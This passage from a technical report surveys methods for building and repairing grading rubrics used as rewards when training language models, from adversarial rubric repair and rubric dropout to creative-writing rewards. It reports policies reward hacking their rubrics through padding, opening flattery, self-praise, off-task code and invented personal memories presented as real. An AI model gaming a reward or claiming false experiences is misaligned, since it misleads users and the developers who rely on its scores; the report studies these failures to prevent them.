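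The loop stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row leave the rubric unchanged. More than half of the prompts stop for the second reason. In one example, a rubric on the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds the missing check.

The team measured how often the rubric score picked the better of two answers, averaged over nine test sets. Rubrics written straight from the question did so 70.1% of the time, and repaired rubrics 77.1%. Most of the gain came from sharper items, since the repairs barely lengthened the rubrics (from 4.4 items to 4.7 on one benchmark). Keeping rubrics short is useful because long ones dilute their essential items.

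The attacker needed to write out the bad answer. When it only described a possible defect, accuracy was 71.7%, and on one set of chat questions accuracy fell from 74.7% to 69.1%, below that of the unrepaired rubrics. When the attacker wrote a passing answer without trying to make it bad, accuracy was 72.8%. Simply asking a model what is wrong with a rubric is therefore unlikely to help much.

The loop can miss defects in two ways. It counts an attack as successful only if the answer earns full marks, but a policy can earn a high reward with a harmful answer that scores 0.95 on a thirty-item rubric. The same model acts as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so any defect it can't recognise will remain after every round.

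### Using sample answers and several roles

The Rubricon pipeline (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) also attacks its rubrics, but first collects evidence about each criterion. For every prompt, it takes five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one. If the strong model's answers meet a criterion more often than the weak model's, the criterion probably favors better answers.

The pipeline drafts five rubrics and keeps the one whose items best separate the strong answers from the weak ones. It adds useful items from the discarded drafts and items for any explicit requirement in the prompt that the rubric misses. It then generates deliberately bad answers, has a reviewer who can't see the rubric list their defects, and adds items to cover them. Next, it generates an answer that tries to satisfy every item, and adds items for whatever the reviewer says a good answer would still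 need. Finally, it removes any item that the weak answers meet clearly more often than the strong ones, and any that an evasive answer could satisfy.

Tkachenko and colleagues judged the rubrics by how closely their ranking of answers from eight other models, some newer than the one that wrote the rubrics, matched the ranking from expert-written rubrics. The rank correlation was 0.359 for a typical first draft. Choosing the best draft, borrowing items and checking the prompt left it almost unchanged, at 0.362. Using the bad answers raised it to 0.388, the largest gain from any single stage, and the search for omissions raised it to 0.395. Pruning brought it to 0.408 and a second round to 0.428. A coding agent free to build rubrics by any method averaged about 0.32, lower than a typical first draft.

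A correlation of 0.43 still leaves a lot of disagreement with the experts. Comparing strong and weak models could also select the wrong items. If the strong model simply writes longer answers, an item that rewards length will look like a good one.

In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model asked to write all of a rubric's criteria at once does so from a single point of view and overlooks whole kinds of quality. They instead have the same model write three to seven criteria in each of five roles (user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist), then pool the results.

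One of their prompts asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ, a US stock exchange with thousands of listings. The single-voice rubric gives points for listing all the companies, so a superficial answer covering a few famous ones can score well. The pooled rubric gives points for admitting that the request is impractical and proposing a sensible scope. The rubrics in *ImpossibleRubrics* rewarded false confidence on this kind of prompt.

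The roles seem to matter more than the number of items. With a small model, accuracy on RewardBench-2, a test of reward models, was 43.9% with five drafts in one voice and 51.2% with five roles. But the pooled rubric can contain many redundant items, because Fu and colleagues treat repetition across roles as a sign of importance and delete only exact duplicates.

### Whether better rubrics trained better models

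The training tests of RubricArmor and multi-role generation both used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 2,000 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table shows scores on BiGGen Bench, a broad test with criteria for each question, and on the hard part of HealthBench.

| Test | Method | Untrained | Rubric written straight from the question | Best rival rubric | Method's own rubric |
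|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGGen Bench | RubricArmor | 63.2 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 65.2 |
| BiGGen Bench | Five roles | 57.8 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 63.7 |
| HealthBench-Hard | RubricArmor | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.6 | 27.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | Five roles | 25.6 | 26.0 | 28.7 | 32.1 |

In both papers, training with the better rubrics produced the better policy. The scores don't show which method is better, though, because the set-ups differ so much that the same untrained model scores 63.2 in one paper and 57.8 in the other.

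Rubricon's test used a larger policy, Qwen3.5-9B, and 1,204 HealthBench prompts. On 500 held-out prompts, graded with physicians' criteria, its final policy scored 0.03 higher than one trained on rubrics from the strongest rival method, a relative gain of 4.5%. It led at every checkpoint, and its final lead held under two other judges. The team didn't train a policy on unrepaired drafts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the repair.

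These are gains in quality, but it is less clear that they come from less gaming. As indirect evidence that they do, Yang, Zhang and colleagues note that RubricArmor still leads on AlpacaEval when the benchmark corrects for length. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, a rival rubric won slightly more comparisons before the correction, 40.0% to 39.6%, but RubricArmor led 33.6% to 31.9% after it.

Their training runs were also short, at about 47 updates each (2,000 prompts, batches of 128 and three passes through the data). In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a weak judge had done no measurable harm by step 50, and the harm appeared after step 200. The settings differ, but these runs probably ended before most reward gaming would begin.

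### Why a fixed rubric goes stale

Repairs made before training have to anticipate answers that the policy hasn't written yet, and a policy can quickly learn to meet nearly all of a rubric's criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Between steps 400 and 600, the policy averaged 98.0% of the available points on its training prompts. GRPO learns only from score differences among answers to the same prompt, so by then the updates depended on the few verdicts that still differed, including the judge's mistakes.

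The remaining items may also be trivial. One prompt asks at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation of the elbow. Its 16 criteria include the right ages, but also the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section headed "Upper Age Limit" and at least two uses of each of two synonyms for the condition. Once every sampled answer gives the right ages, only items like the last three can give the answers different scores.

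A fixed criterion also gives the policy a stable target to exploit. If the policy learns to satisfy "well organised" with a tidy bulleted summary, later training steps keep reinforcing that trick on every prompt whose rubric contains the same generic item.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why reward errors among the best answers do the most damage. Training usually balances raising the policy's reward against keeping it close to the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away, a standard result is that the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the original model writes four kinds of reply equally often, β is 0.1 and the reward is accurate.

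| Reply | True quality and reward | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor | 0.2 | 25% | 0.02% |
| Poor | 0.3 | 25% | 0.07% |
| Very good | 0.9 | 25% | 27% |
| Excellent | 1.0 | 25% | 73% |

If the reward mixes up the two bad replies, nothing noticeable changes, because the policy hardly ever writes them. If it mixes up the two good ones, 73% of the output is very good rather than excellent, and average quality falls from 0.97 to 0.93. Giving the poor reply full marks is a much worse error, because that reply then makes up 42% of the output and average quality drops to 0.69. So a rubric can score bad answers inaccurately as long as it keeps them out of the top group, where it has to distinguish excellent answers from both very good ones and imitations.

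The original model seldom writes excellent answers, so it is hard to learn from its output what they look like. Zhang and colleagues therefore collect varied, strong answers from other models or by rewriting, and have a language model write criteria that separate them. A conventional reward model trained on those answers could learn the other models' quirks of style. *Chasing the Tail* argues that a written rubric avoids this because it ignores whatever its items don't mention. For the same reason, a rubric doesn't penalize faults that nobody listed.

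They report that such rubrics substantially reduce over-optimisation. Other teams' results were mixed. The method was the strongest alternative to RubricArmor at picking the better of two answers, but in Fu and colleagues' training test it scored 61.1 on BiGGen Bench, below the 62.0 for a single-voice rubric written with access to one sample answer. The criteria also stay fixed once training starts, while the policy's best answers keep changing.

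### Adding criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method that updates the rubric as the policy learns. A language model (OpenAI's o3-mini in the main experiments) compares answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy. It turns the important differences into new criteria, which the judge applies along with the old ones. For example, if the current policy has started putting the signs of dehydration late in its answers and the reference policy hasn't, the comparison could produce a criterion that they appear in the first paragraph.

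The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general and expert prompts and tested it on fixed rubrics that contained none of the new criteria, which kept the policy's own behaviour from influencing the test. OnlineRubrics did better than fixed human-written rubrics and a plain Likert score.

Later comparisons by other teams are less favourable to OnlineRubrics. In Ryu and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained with OnlineRubrics padded its answers almost as much as the one trained on the ordinary rubric score. A model that compares two padded answers may well write more criteria about what to include.

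*DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics to train a model for deep research, which involves searching the web and writing a report with citations. The model's instructions require it to support every non-trivial claim with evidence, attach each citation to the exact claim it supports, and cite only sources its searches returned. A rubric written beforehand can require citations, but it can't list what the searches will find or which findings will conflict.

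*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the evolving-rubric method as extracting new criteria by comparing all the sampled answers to the same prompt. If some reports on a drug mention that a key trial was withdrawn and others rely on it, the comparison can produce a criterion that separates the current answers, as GRPO requires. But if every report relies on the withdrawn trial, comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

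Li, Song and colleagues see a shared weakness in OnlineRubrics and evolving rubrics. Neither method compares the policy's answers with a known good answer, so the new criteria may reflect incidental differences. Both also add new criteria without removing the flawed ones.

### How CARE uses a reference answer

CARE gives every prompt a reference answer before training starts. GPT-4.1 writes the answer with access to the rubric, and two stronger models must accept it before the prompt enters the training set. At each training step, the judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with the reference answer.

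If the policy's answer meets the wording of a criterion but not its intent, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a constraint against the trick. Any answer that breaks such a constraint gets a reward of 0. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", so the policy wrote Python code. The new constraint requires a broadcast script. In another case, the policy answered an Arabic prompt in a mixture of Arabic, Chinese characters and symbols, and the new constraint requires Arabic throughout.

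If the judge finds no trick, it looks for the most important remaining difference in quality and makes the rubric more demanding. For example, a rubric on how music affects plants required "detailed examples and specific studies", and the policy satisfied it with general remarks about possible mechanisms. The revised item requires at least two named studies or experiments. If the policy's answer is better than the reference answer, its advantage becomes the criterion, so the reference isn't meant to be an upper limit.

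Li, Song and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 9,000 prompts. InfoBench and FollowBench measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and Arena-Hard 2.0 measures how often its answers beat another model's.

| Training | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| Fixed rubric | 5.3 | 83.3 | 75.6 |
| Fixed rubric and two generic criteria | 6.0 | 84.6 | 76.3 |
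| OnlineRubrics | 6.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 |
| CARE | 10.8 | 86.7 | 78.4 |

The team also tracked how often the policy's answers beat GPT-4.1's over 300 training steps, this time starting from the base version of the model. With a fixed rubric, the win rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. Generic criteria delayed the fall until about step 220. Only CARE's win rate was still rising at the end, when it reached 47%. Three repeated runs also showed the late rise.

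Both halves of the method contributed. When the method only made the rubric more demanding, performance improved quickly, peaked around step 200 and then declined, whereas when it only blocked tricks, performance stayed stable but levelled off lower.

The reference answer was essential. Without it, a version that only blocked tricks scored 77.4 on InfoBench, worse than the fixed rubric's 81.2. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about tricks when it had a reference answer and with 67.1% when it didn't. Wrong decisions are harmful because a mistaken constraint gives good answers a reward of zero.

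The win rate compares the policy with GPT-4.1, whose answers guided every rubric revision, so the curve partly shows the policy catching up with that model. The policy also saw each prompt only about three times, and a revision takes effect the next time the prompt comes up, so for most rubrics only about two revisions could affect training. The improvement lasted 300 steps, three times as long as with the fixed rubric, but this doesn't establish that it would continue.

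### Rubric Dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues published a much simpler remedy, Rubric Dropout, in August 2026. It leaves the rubrics unchanged, but at every training step it ignores a random share of each rubric's criteria, keeping at least three, and computes the usual weighted score from the rest. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra judging. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

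Scoring each training step on a random selection of rubric criteria keeps the policy from relying on any one of them. The idea comes from neural-network dropout, which switches off random units during training for the same reason. A stock phrase that satisfies "well organised" earns points only on the steps that include that criterion, while an answer that is better in many ways will usually score well on any selection.

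The trainer must grade all the sampled answers to a prompt on the same selection of rubric items. Suppose two identical replies to the parent meet every item except dosage. If the trainer drops dosage for the first, that reply scores 13/13, or 1.00, on the remaining three items (5 points for dehydration, 3 for fluids and 5 for aspirin). If the trainer drops dehydration for the second, that reply scores 8/10, or 0.80. GRPO would then reinforce the first reply and discourage the second, though they are identical.

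Dropping rubric items at random makes the reward noisier but doesn't change what it favours on average. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an answer's expected lead over its group only shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose two answers are each 5 points ahead of their group, one because of a single item worth 5 and the other because of five items worth 1 each. If the trainer drops each item with a probability of one half, the first answer loses its whole lead on half of the steps, and the second on only 1 step in 32. Training therefore moves more slowly towards answers that depend on one criterion.

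Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have proved the mechanism. One drawback of dropping criteria is that the aspirin item is a single criterion with a large weight, so a reply that recommends aspirin isn't penalized for it on the steps that drop that item. They suggest exempting criteria that must always count from being dropped, but they haven't tested this.

### Block dropout

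Randomly dropping rubric items works less well when some items are near-duplicates. For example, the rubric on nursemaid's elbow has four items about the anatomical reason for the age limit. If each item is dropped independently with probability one half, at least one of the four remains about 94% of the time, so the policy is rewarded for the same explanation at almost every step.

Block dropout keeps or drops such items together, so the explanation earns no points on about half of the steps. The team forms the blocks once, before training, using a model that turns sentences into vectors to group criteria with similar wording. It splits very large groups because their criteria tend to share a topic without repeating a requirement.

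Block dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, is doubtful. That was the only setting the team ran twice, and block dropout led 25.9 to 23.1 in one pair of runs but trailed 25.1 to 26.2 in the other.

### What dropout achieved

The team trained on RubricHub and tested on HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini (the training judge) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the stronger judge) graded the same test answers.

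In the undefended medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 points to 44. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, average of steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average of steps 400–600 | Science, fall from peak by step 600 |
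|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 21.5 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 18.0 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 16.4 |

Dropping about half of the criteria raised scores by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The gains in science were largest on demanding items. The share of comparison items that the stronger judge accepted rose from 41.9% to 55.9%, while the share for items asking for examples rose only from 59.5% to 63.4%. The science policy trained without this defense eventually filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all its answers late in training hit the length limit.

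The medical gain is less certain than the science gain. At 4 billion parameters, two runs of ordinary dropout with the same settings scored 26.2 and 23.1, while the undefended policy scored 23.2, so only the first run shows a gain. The 8-billion-parameter medical gain of 2.0 comes from a single run and is smaller than the 3.1-point gap between those two runs, so it could be chance. The science gain is more than twice that gap.

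Dropping 60% of the rubric items left the medical score half a point below the undefended run, probably because too few items remained to cover what makes an answer good. POW3R takes the opposite approach and gives extra weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers. It scored 27.0, below the undefended run's 28.2, possibly because those criteria are the ones the policy is learning to exploit.

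Dropping half the criteria made the decline in the science score smaller, but the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The dropout policy stayed ahead when the team extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two passes through the data, so the method does more than postpone the same collapse.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Extra work | What it assumes about the judge | Result over training |
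|---|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | Dozens of model calls per prompt, once | It recognises a serious defect when someone points to it | Better final scores after about 47 updates |
| Rubricon | About 2,500 verdicts per prompt, plus the probes, once | It grades single items well enough to compare strong and weak answers | Ahead of a rival rubric at every checkpoint |
| Five roles | Five model calls per prompt, once | It can apply a longer and partly repetitive list | Better final scores |
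| OnlineRubrics | Comparisons throughout training | The comparing model picks out the differences that matter | Gains in its own test, padding in a later one |
| CARE | One reference answer per prompt, then one or two calls per prompt at each step | It spots a trick when it has a good answer beside it | No decline in 300 steps |
| Rubric Dropout | None, or one grouping pass for blocks | Its exploitable mistakes are concentrated in a few criteria | A smaller decline |

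Rubricon's repair takes an estimated 2,500 verdicts per prompt, since it involves grading five drafts of about 20 items three times on each of eight sample answers. The medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues needed about 2,100 per prompt for the whole of training, so this repair can take as much judging as the training itself. It makes most sense for rubrics that several training runs will share.

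None of these methods replaces the training judge, and a better rubric helps only partly if the judge misreads it. RubricArmor comes closest to dealing with this, because its attacks have to get past the judge. If the judge accepts "a cautious partial dose" as 150 mEq, the repair can reword the item until the judge rejects that answer. RubricArmor's rubrics raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on one benchmark from 63.4% to 71.5%. For this to work in training, the developer should run the attacks against the judge that will produce the reward.

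CARE has the best evidence of preventing a decline, but it needs a model that writes better answers than the policy does. A developer training a small model can buy those answers, but one training a frontier model would have to rely on human experts.

Dropout can't add a missing criterion. Every random selection from the padded fever rubric still rewards the paragraph on what a fever is and leaves the false claim about antibiotics unpenalized. Dropout also helps little if a developer already checks the policy with a stronger judge. The science policy trained without dropout scored 67.5 at its best checkpoint, about ten points more than the dropout policy averaged late in training. When both runs are stopped at their best checkpoints, dropout's advantage shrinks to 2.3 points in science and 0.3 in medicine.

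A sensible plan starts with the easiest repairs. A developer can attack a few dozen rubrics by hand in an afternoon to learn what kinds of fault the rubric writer tends to leave. If the faults are common, automated attacks on the whole collection are worthwhile. Dropout takes no extra effort and can go into the first run, with the most important safety items exempt. Revising criteria during training is the most complicated option, and it is worth the trouble when the stronger judge's score stops rising well before the policy is good enough.

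## Training models to write with rubrics

The fixes described so far require a person or model to recognise a bad answer and identify what is wrong with it. This is harder with fiction, because two careful readers can disagree about which of two stories is better, and neither may be able to state a rule that explains their choice.

Suppose a user asks for a story of at most 400 words about an old lighthouse keeper who finds a message in a bottle. Four criteria are easy to check:

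- The story has at most 400 words.
- The keeper has a name.
- The keeper finds a message in a bottle.
- The story reaches an ending and doesn't just break off.

Two invented stories both score 1.00 on the rubric. In one, the keeper reads a drowned captain's warning during a storm and vows to keep the lamp burning. In the other, he finds a child's note asking for a reply and spends the evening looking for a pen that works, because he hasn't written to anyone in years. Some readers would find the first stale, and others would find the second slight. Since the scores are equal, the reward gives GRPO no basis for favouring either story.

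Adding criteria helps less with stories than it does in medicine. "The story includes a sensory detail" is easy to judge, but the policy can satisfy it with a stock detail like the smell of salt. "The message changes the keeper's life" rules out good stories in which nothing changes. "The ending is moving" gives the judge no guidance on what makes an ending moving. Criteria written from a reference story don't solve the problem, because they tend to reward stories that resemble it.

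### How Rubric Anchors built its criteria

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Ant Group and Zhejiang University, tried to write such qualities down in more than 10,000 rubrics. They used the rubrics to train Qwen3-30B-A3B and called the resulting model Rubicon-preview. It is unrelated to the Rubricon repair pipeline described earlier.

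People wrote some of the rubrics, language models wrote others, and the two took turns working on the rest. A rubric may cover a single prompt, a dataset or a whole type of task. The team usually wrote the rubric before collecting the prompts, on the principle that checking an answer should be much easier than writing one.

For creative and empathetic writing, experts first named the qualities that mattered to them. The team then found texts with those qualities in its own collection and used them to generate similar tasks. The resulting general rubric has only three criteria: whether the answer connects with the user's feelings, offers real insight, and is well composed. The judge also has instructions to treat formulaic answers as deficient.

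A judge rates these broad qualities on a scale, so the rubric is closer to three Likert scores than to the yes/no lists in the rest of this report. The experts chose what the judge should look at, but the judge still has to decide what counts as insight.

For requirements that a program can check, the team instead had a language model generate thousands of short Python programs, each paired with a writing task. One published program gives an article a point if it contains the word "education" at least once.

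### How the scores combine

The simplest way to combine the ratings is the weighted sum. Huang and colleagues list four refinements:

- **Veto.** Failing one critical criterion cancels the credit from all the others.
- **Saturation.** Beyond a certain level, further improvement on one criterion earns less and less, so the policy gains more by working on its weaknesses.
- **Interaction.** The reward can depend on how two criteria combine, for example if vivid detail matters more when the plot is coherent.
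- **Stretching.** The formula widens the gaps between high scores, where ratings tend to bunch.

Saturation makes sense for fiction, since a story isn't better for having thirty images instead of ten. But the paper doesn't test any of the four separately, so it gives no basis for choosing among them.

The team selected just over 5,000 training examples from a collection of more than 900,000. It dropped prompts on which the starting model already scored very high, because there was little left to learn, and prompts with very low scores, which were often noisy.

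Huang and colleagues also trained in two stages, because training on one kind of rubric made the policy worse at other kinds of task. A policy trained only on creativity and empathy lost 5.9 points on IFEval and 6.0 on Collie, two tests of following exact instructions. A policy trained only on instructions lost 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence. They call this the seesaw effect. They trained on instructions first and added the creative tasks afterwards, which they describe as a practical workaround that may not be the best solution.

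### Flattery and self-praise

Early in training, the policy learned to raise its score without writing better. It opened answers by praising the user's question, and it praised its own answers, for example by adding a closing note that the text was comprehensive and well structured. A judge rating composition may treat such a note as evidence of good composition. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* later deliberately introduced a bias towards self-praise into a judge.

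Huang and colleagues found both habits by reading answers with suspiciously high rewards. They added a filter to all later training that gives zero reward to any answer that praises the question in its first sentence or praises itself anywhere, however good the rest is. A veto makes sense because, with a small deduction, a policy could keep flattering whenever flattery raised the reward by more than the deduction.

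The team reports that the filter prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer useful training, but gives no figures. The filter is also narrow. Taken literally, its published instructions would pass an answer that begins "Sure. What a thoughtful question!", because the first sentence is only "Sure." They would also pass praise of the user, since they cover only praise of the question. The team calls the filter deterministic, but the published version is a prompt for a language model, which can misread borderline cases.

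### What Rubric Anchors achieved

| Test | What it measures | Before training | Rubicon-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing V3 | Fiction | 77.82 | 81.89 |
| WritingBench | Many kinds of writing | 75.65 | 80.11 |
| Judgemark V2 | How well a model grades writing | 56.20 | 69.20 |
| EQ-Bench3 | Emotional intelligence | 73.35 | 79.55 |
| IFEval | Exact instructions | 83.55 | 81.70 |
| Collie | Exact instructions | 35.77 | 40.27 |
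| IFScale | Many instructions at once | 54.68 | 60.79 |
| Average | | 65.29 | 70.50 |

The paper's main result is an average gain of 5.2 points, which puts the model 2.4 points ahead of the far larger DeepSeek-V3. The biggest gain was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades others' writing. Without Judgemark, the average gain is 3.9 points. On the two tests of writing itself, the model gained a little over 4 points.

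After training, the policy improved slightly on general knowledge and on two mathematics competitions, but it fell from 63.0 to 60.4 on GPQA-Diamond and from 63.8 to 59.4 on a programming test. The claim that training left other abilities intact is therefore only partly right.

Language models grade the creative-writing tests, so these scores are evidence of what model judges like. Huang and colleagues also collected human feedback at scale but published no figures from it. They say only that the benchmarks did not consistently reflect this feedback, and they blame the benchmarks for the mismatch. It could equally mean that human readers liked the writing less than the model judges did.

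*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) trained the same starting model with a different mix of rewards. The model's average score rose from 60.7 to 65.4, and it improved on all five tests. The paper contrasts this result with Rubicon-preview's but warns that the two projects used different data and settings, so the comparison can't show which reward is better.

### Tone and sameness in the published stories

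Huang and colleagues also claim that rubrics can control style. Their rubric for "plain narrative" calls for short, simple sentences, physical detail, restrained emotion, and wisdom that emerges from events without a lecture. Their evidence is a set of sample answers, some of which fit the rubric poorly.

The untrained model, asked when it had felt most alive, replied that it had no such experiences and asked about the user's. The model trained on the plain-narrative rubric described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with the line "My body was a symphony of ache". This sounds less like a chatbot, but it isn't plain or restrained. The model also invented the story without telling the user. In a similar example in Chinese, the model wrote in its chain of thought that an AI has no real experiences and can invent a story instead, then presented an invented childhood as a memory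 in its answer. The rubric rewards an authentic voice but has no item for honesty about who is speaking.

Another published prompt asks for the start of a story about a lighthouse keeper and a message in a bottle. Rubicon-preview's version quotes the message in English, then adds that it is in a script the keeper can't read. The trained model made this mistake even though the general rubric includes logical coherence as part of composition.

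The two stories also suggest that training changed the model's ideas very little. Both before and after training, the keeper is called Elias, the bottle has a wax seal with a serpent on it, and some writing warns that the light is deceptive. When another prompt asked what a character packs before leaving home forever, both versions of the model wrote lists with headings that included a photograph and a notebook of half-finished poems, and both characters left a piano behind.

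One sample from each model can't show how common such repetition is, and Huang and colleagues don't measure it. A rubric applied to one story at a time can't detect it either, since each story can get full marks even if all sixteen sampled keepers are called Elias. The reward may even make the stories less varied, because GRPO reinforces whichever kind of story scores best and gives no credit for being different. Outside fiction, the science policy that Yang and colleagues trained without dropout became similarly repetitive. To check for this, a developer could sample a hundred openings to the same prompt before and after training and count the repeated names and plot devices.

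### Writing-Zero compares whole texts

Other teams had a judge compare complete texts. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained models at Alibaba, mostly on Chinese writing tasks, with a reward that works in four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the trainer picks one of them at random as a temporary reference.
2. The judge reads the reference next to another answer from the group. It writes down principles that suit this prompt and this pair, and then a critique.
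3. It gives each of the two texts a score from 0 to 10.
4. The other answer gets a reward of +1 if it scored higher than the reference, and −1 if it didn't.

The trainer discards a prompt when almost all answers beat the reference or almost all lose to it, because the policy learns little from such a lopsided group. The reference improves along with the policy, so it doesn't become outdated as a fixed rubric can.

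The judge writes its criteria after seeing the texts. It could criticize one lighthouse story for stating its moral in the last line, which a rubric writer might never have thought to forbid. Jia and colleagues trained the judge on about 10,000 pairs of texts with known preferences, rewarding it for choosing the preferred text.

The team also trained a policy with a preference reward model, and its answers became largely unreadable. It still scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, the highest score in the comparison, while Writing-Zero scored 8.29. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which trained a model for very long texts with three reward models, reports 8.69. So a good WritingBench score, including Rubicon-preview's, needs to be backed by other evidence.

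Jia and colleagues also scored the texts with another reward model, which they had trained on human preferences and which agreed well with people on their test prompts. The gibberish policy scored 2.83 and Writing-Zero scored 3.84. About 22% of the gibberish policy's average answer explained or praised what it had written, compared with 4% for Writing-Zero.

People then compared texts for 166 prompts. For this test the team used Writing-R1, which it had trained in the same way from a model that already wrote well.

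| Writing-R1 compared with | Better | About the same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 47 | 106 | 13 |
| The same model trained on the preference reward model | 28 | 120 | 18 |

The gain over the starting model is convincing, but the lead over ordinary preference training could easily be chance, and readers saw no clear difference on 72% of the prompts in that comparison. On this evidence, comparing whole texts prevented a collapse in the weaker model, but it isn't yet clear that it produces better prose than a reward model that doesn't collapse.

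### RLMR separates rules from taste

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, limits checklists to the user's explicit requirements, which suit that format. It also uses a preference reward model for writing, trained on 200,000 pairs of texts that people had compared. Qwen2.5-72B turns the explicit requirements into a checklist, and a text passes only if it meets every item. The team chose this all-or-nothing rule because a slogan that exceeds its word limit is useless to the client, however many other requirements it meets.

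The two verdicts could simply be averaged, but then a stylish text that breaks a rule can still beat a duller one that follows it. RLMR subtracts a penalty from every text that breaks a rule, and makes it just large enough to put all of them below the group's average. In a group of n texts, of which k break a rule, the penalty must be at least

(n × best rule-breaking score + n × margin − sum of all scores) / (n − k)

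Suppose the policy writes three lighthouse stories with quality scores of 8, 7 and 4, and the best one is over the word limit. With a margin of 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The scores become 4, 7 and 4, which average 5, so GRPO reinforces only the story that scored 7.

The rule can also reward weak writing. If the scores are 8, 8 and 3, and only the last story keeps to the limit, the penalty is 8 and the scores become 0, 0 and 3. GRPO then reinforces the story that originally scored lowest. When every text breaks a rule, the trainer discards the group.

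The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. Claude models scored both writing tests. WritingBench uses five criteria for each prompt. For WriteEval, human experts had picked the best of six models' answers to each prompt without knowing which model wrote each one. Claude Opus 4 then judged whether Qwen's answer was better than the one they picked.

| Reward | WritingBench (out of 10) | WriteEval (wins) | ComplexBench | IFEval |
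|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8 | 83.4 |
| Preference model only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4 | 80.4 |
| Checklist only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Plain average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9 | 84.0 |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0 | 86.7 |

Rewarding only the checklist produced worse writing than no training, and rewarding only preference made the model worse at following instructions. The full RLMR method also discards unhelpful groups of answers during training. Without this step, it scored 7.34 on WritingBench. If the plain-average run also lacked this step, most of RLMR's lead there comes from the filtering rather than the penalty.

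Human experts also compared texts in pairs, and Liao and colleagues report a 72.75% win rate for RLMR. This is the strongest result from human evaluation for any of these writing methods, and RLMR doesn't try to break literary quality into separate criteria.

### Rubric-ARM learns the list from preferences

A team that wants to keep a written rubric can also train the model that writes it. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Rubric-ARM. One small model reads a prompt and writes a rubric. Another reads the rubric and two answers, comments on each criterion and picks the answer it judges better. Both models get a reward when that choice matches the preference recorded in the data.

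The rubric writer and the judge train in turns, each staying fixed while the other learns. If both changed at once, the judge would be learning to apply rubrics that kept changing. The judge goes first because rubrics vary a lot early in training, and an inconsistent judge would give the rubric writer misleading rewards.

Averaged over ten sets of answer pairs, Rubric-ARM picked the preferred answer 74.8% of the time, compared with 70.1% for an earlier version with separately trained parts and 58.9% for the same small model without any training. Xu and colleagues also report that policies trained with Rubric-ARM as the reward improved. They cite creative writing as one reason for the work, but the test sets are mostly about chat and following instructions, so the result is only indirect evidence about fiction.

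In one baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked the better answer, first directly and then with a rubric written by GPT-4.1-mini. The rubric helped most on precise instructions, where the task was already a list of requirements, raising accuracy from 13.2% to 42.5%. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 71.4%, and on one set of ordinary chat questions it fell from 89.6% to 79.6%.

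### Whether taste can be itemised

Some developers hold that enough specific criteria will approximate taste. Among the writing projects, Rubric-ARM supports this best, since its trained rubric writer and judge can recover many of the preferences in their data. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Hashemi and colleagues in which ratings on several separate qualities came close to human judgements. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, both model judges preferred the rubric-trained policy for creative writing. *Writer-R1* (2026) uses the rubric for the reward and also shows it to the policy during writing.

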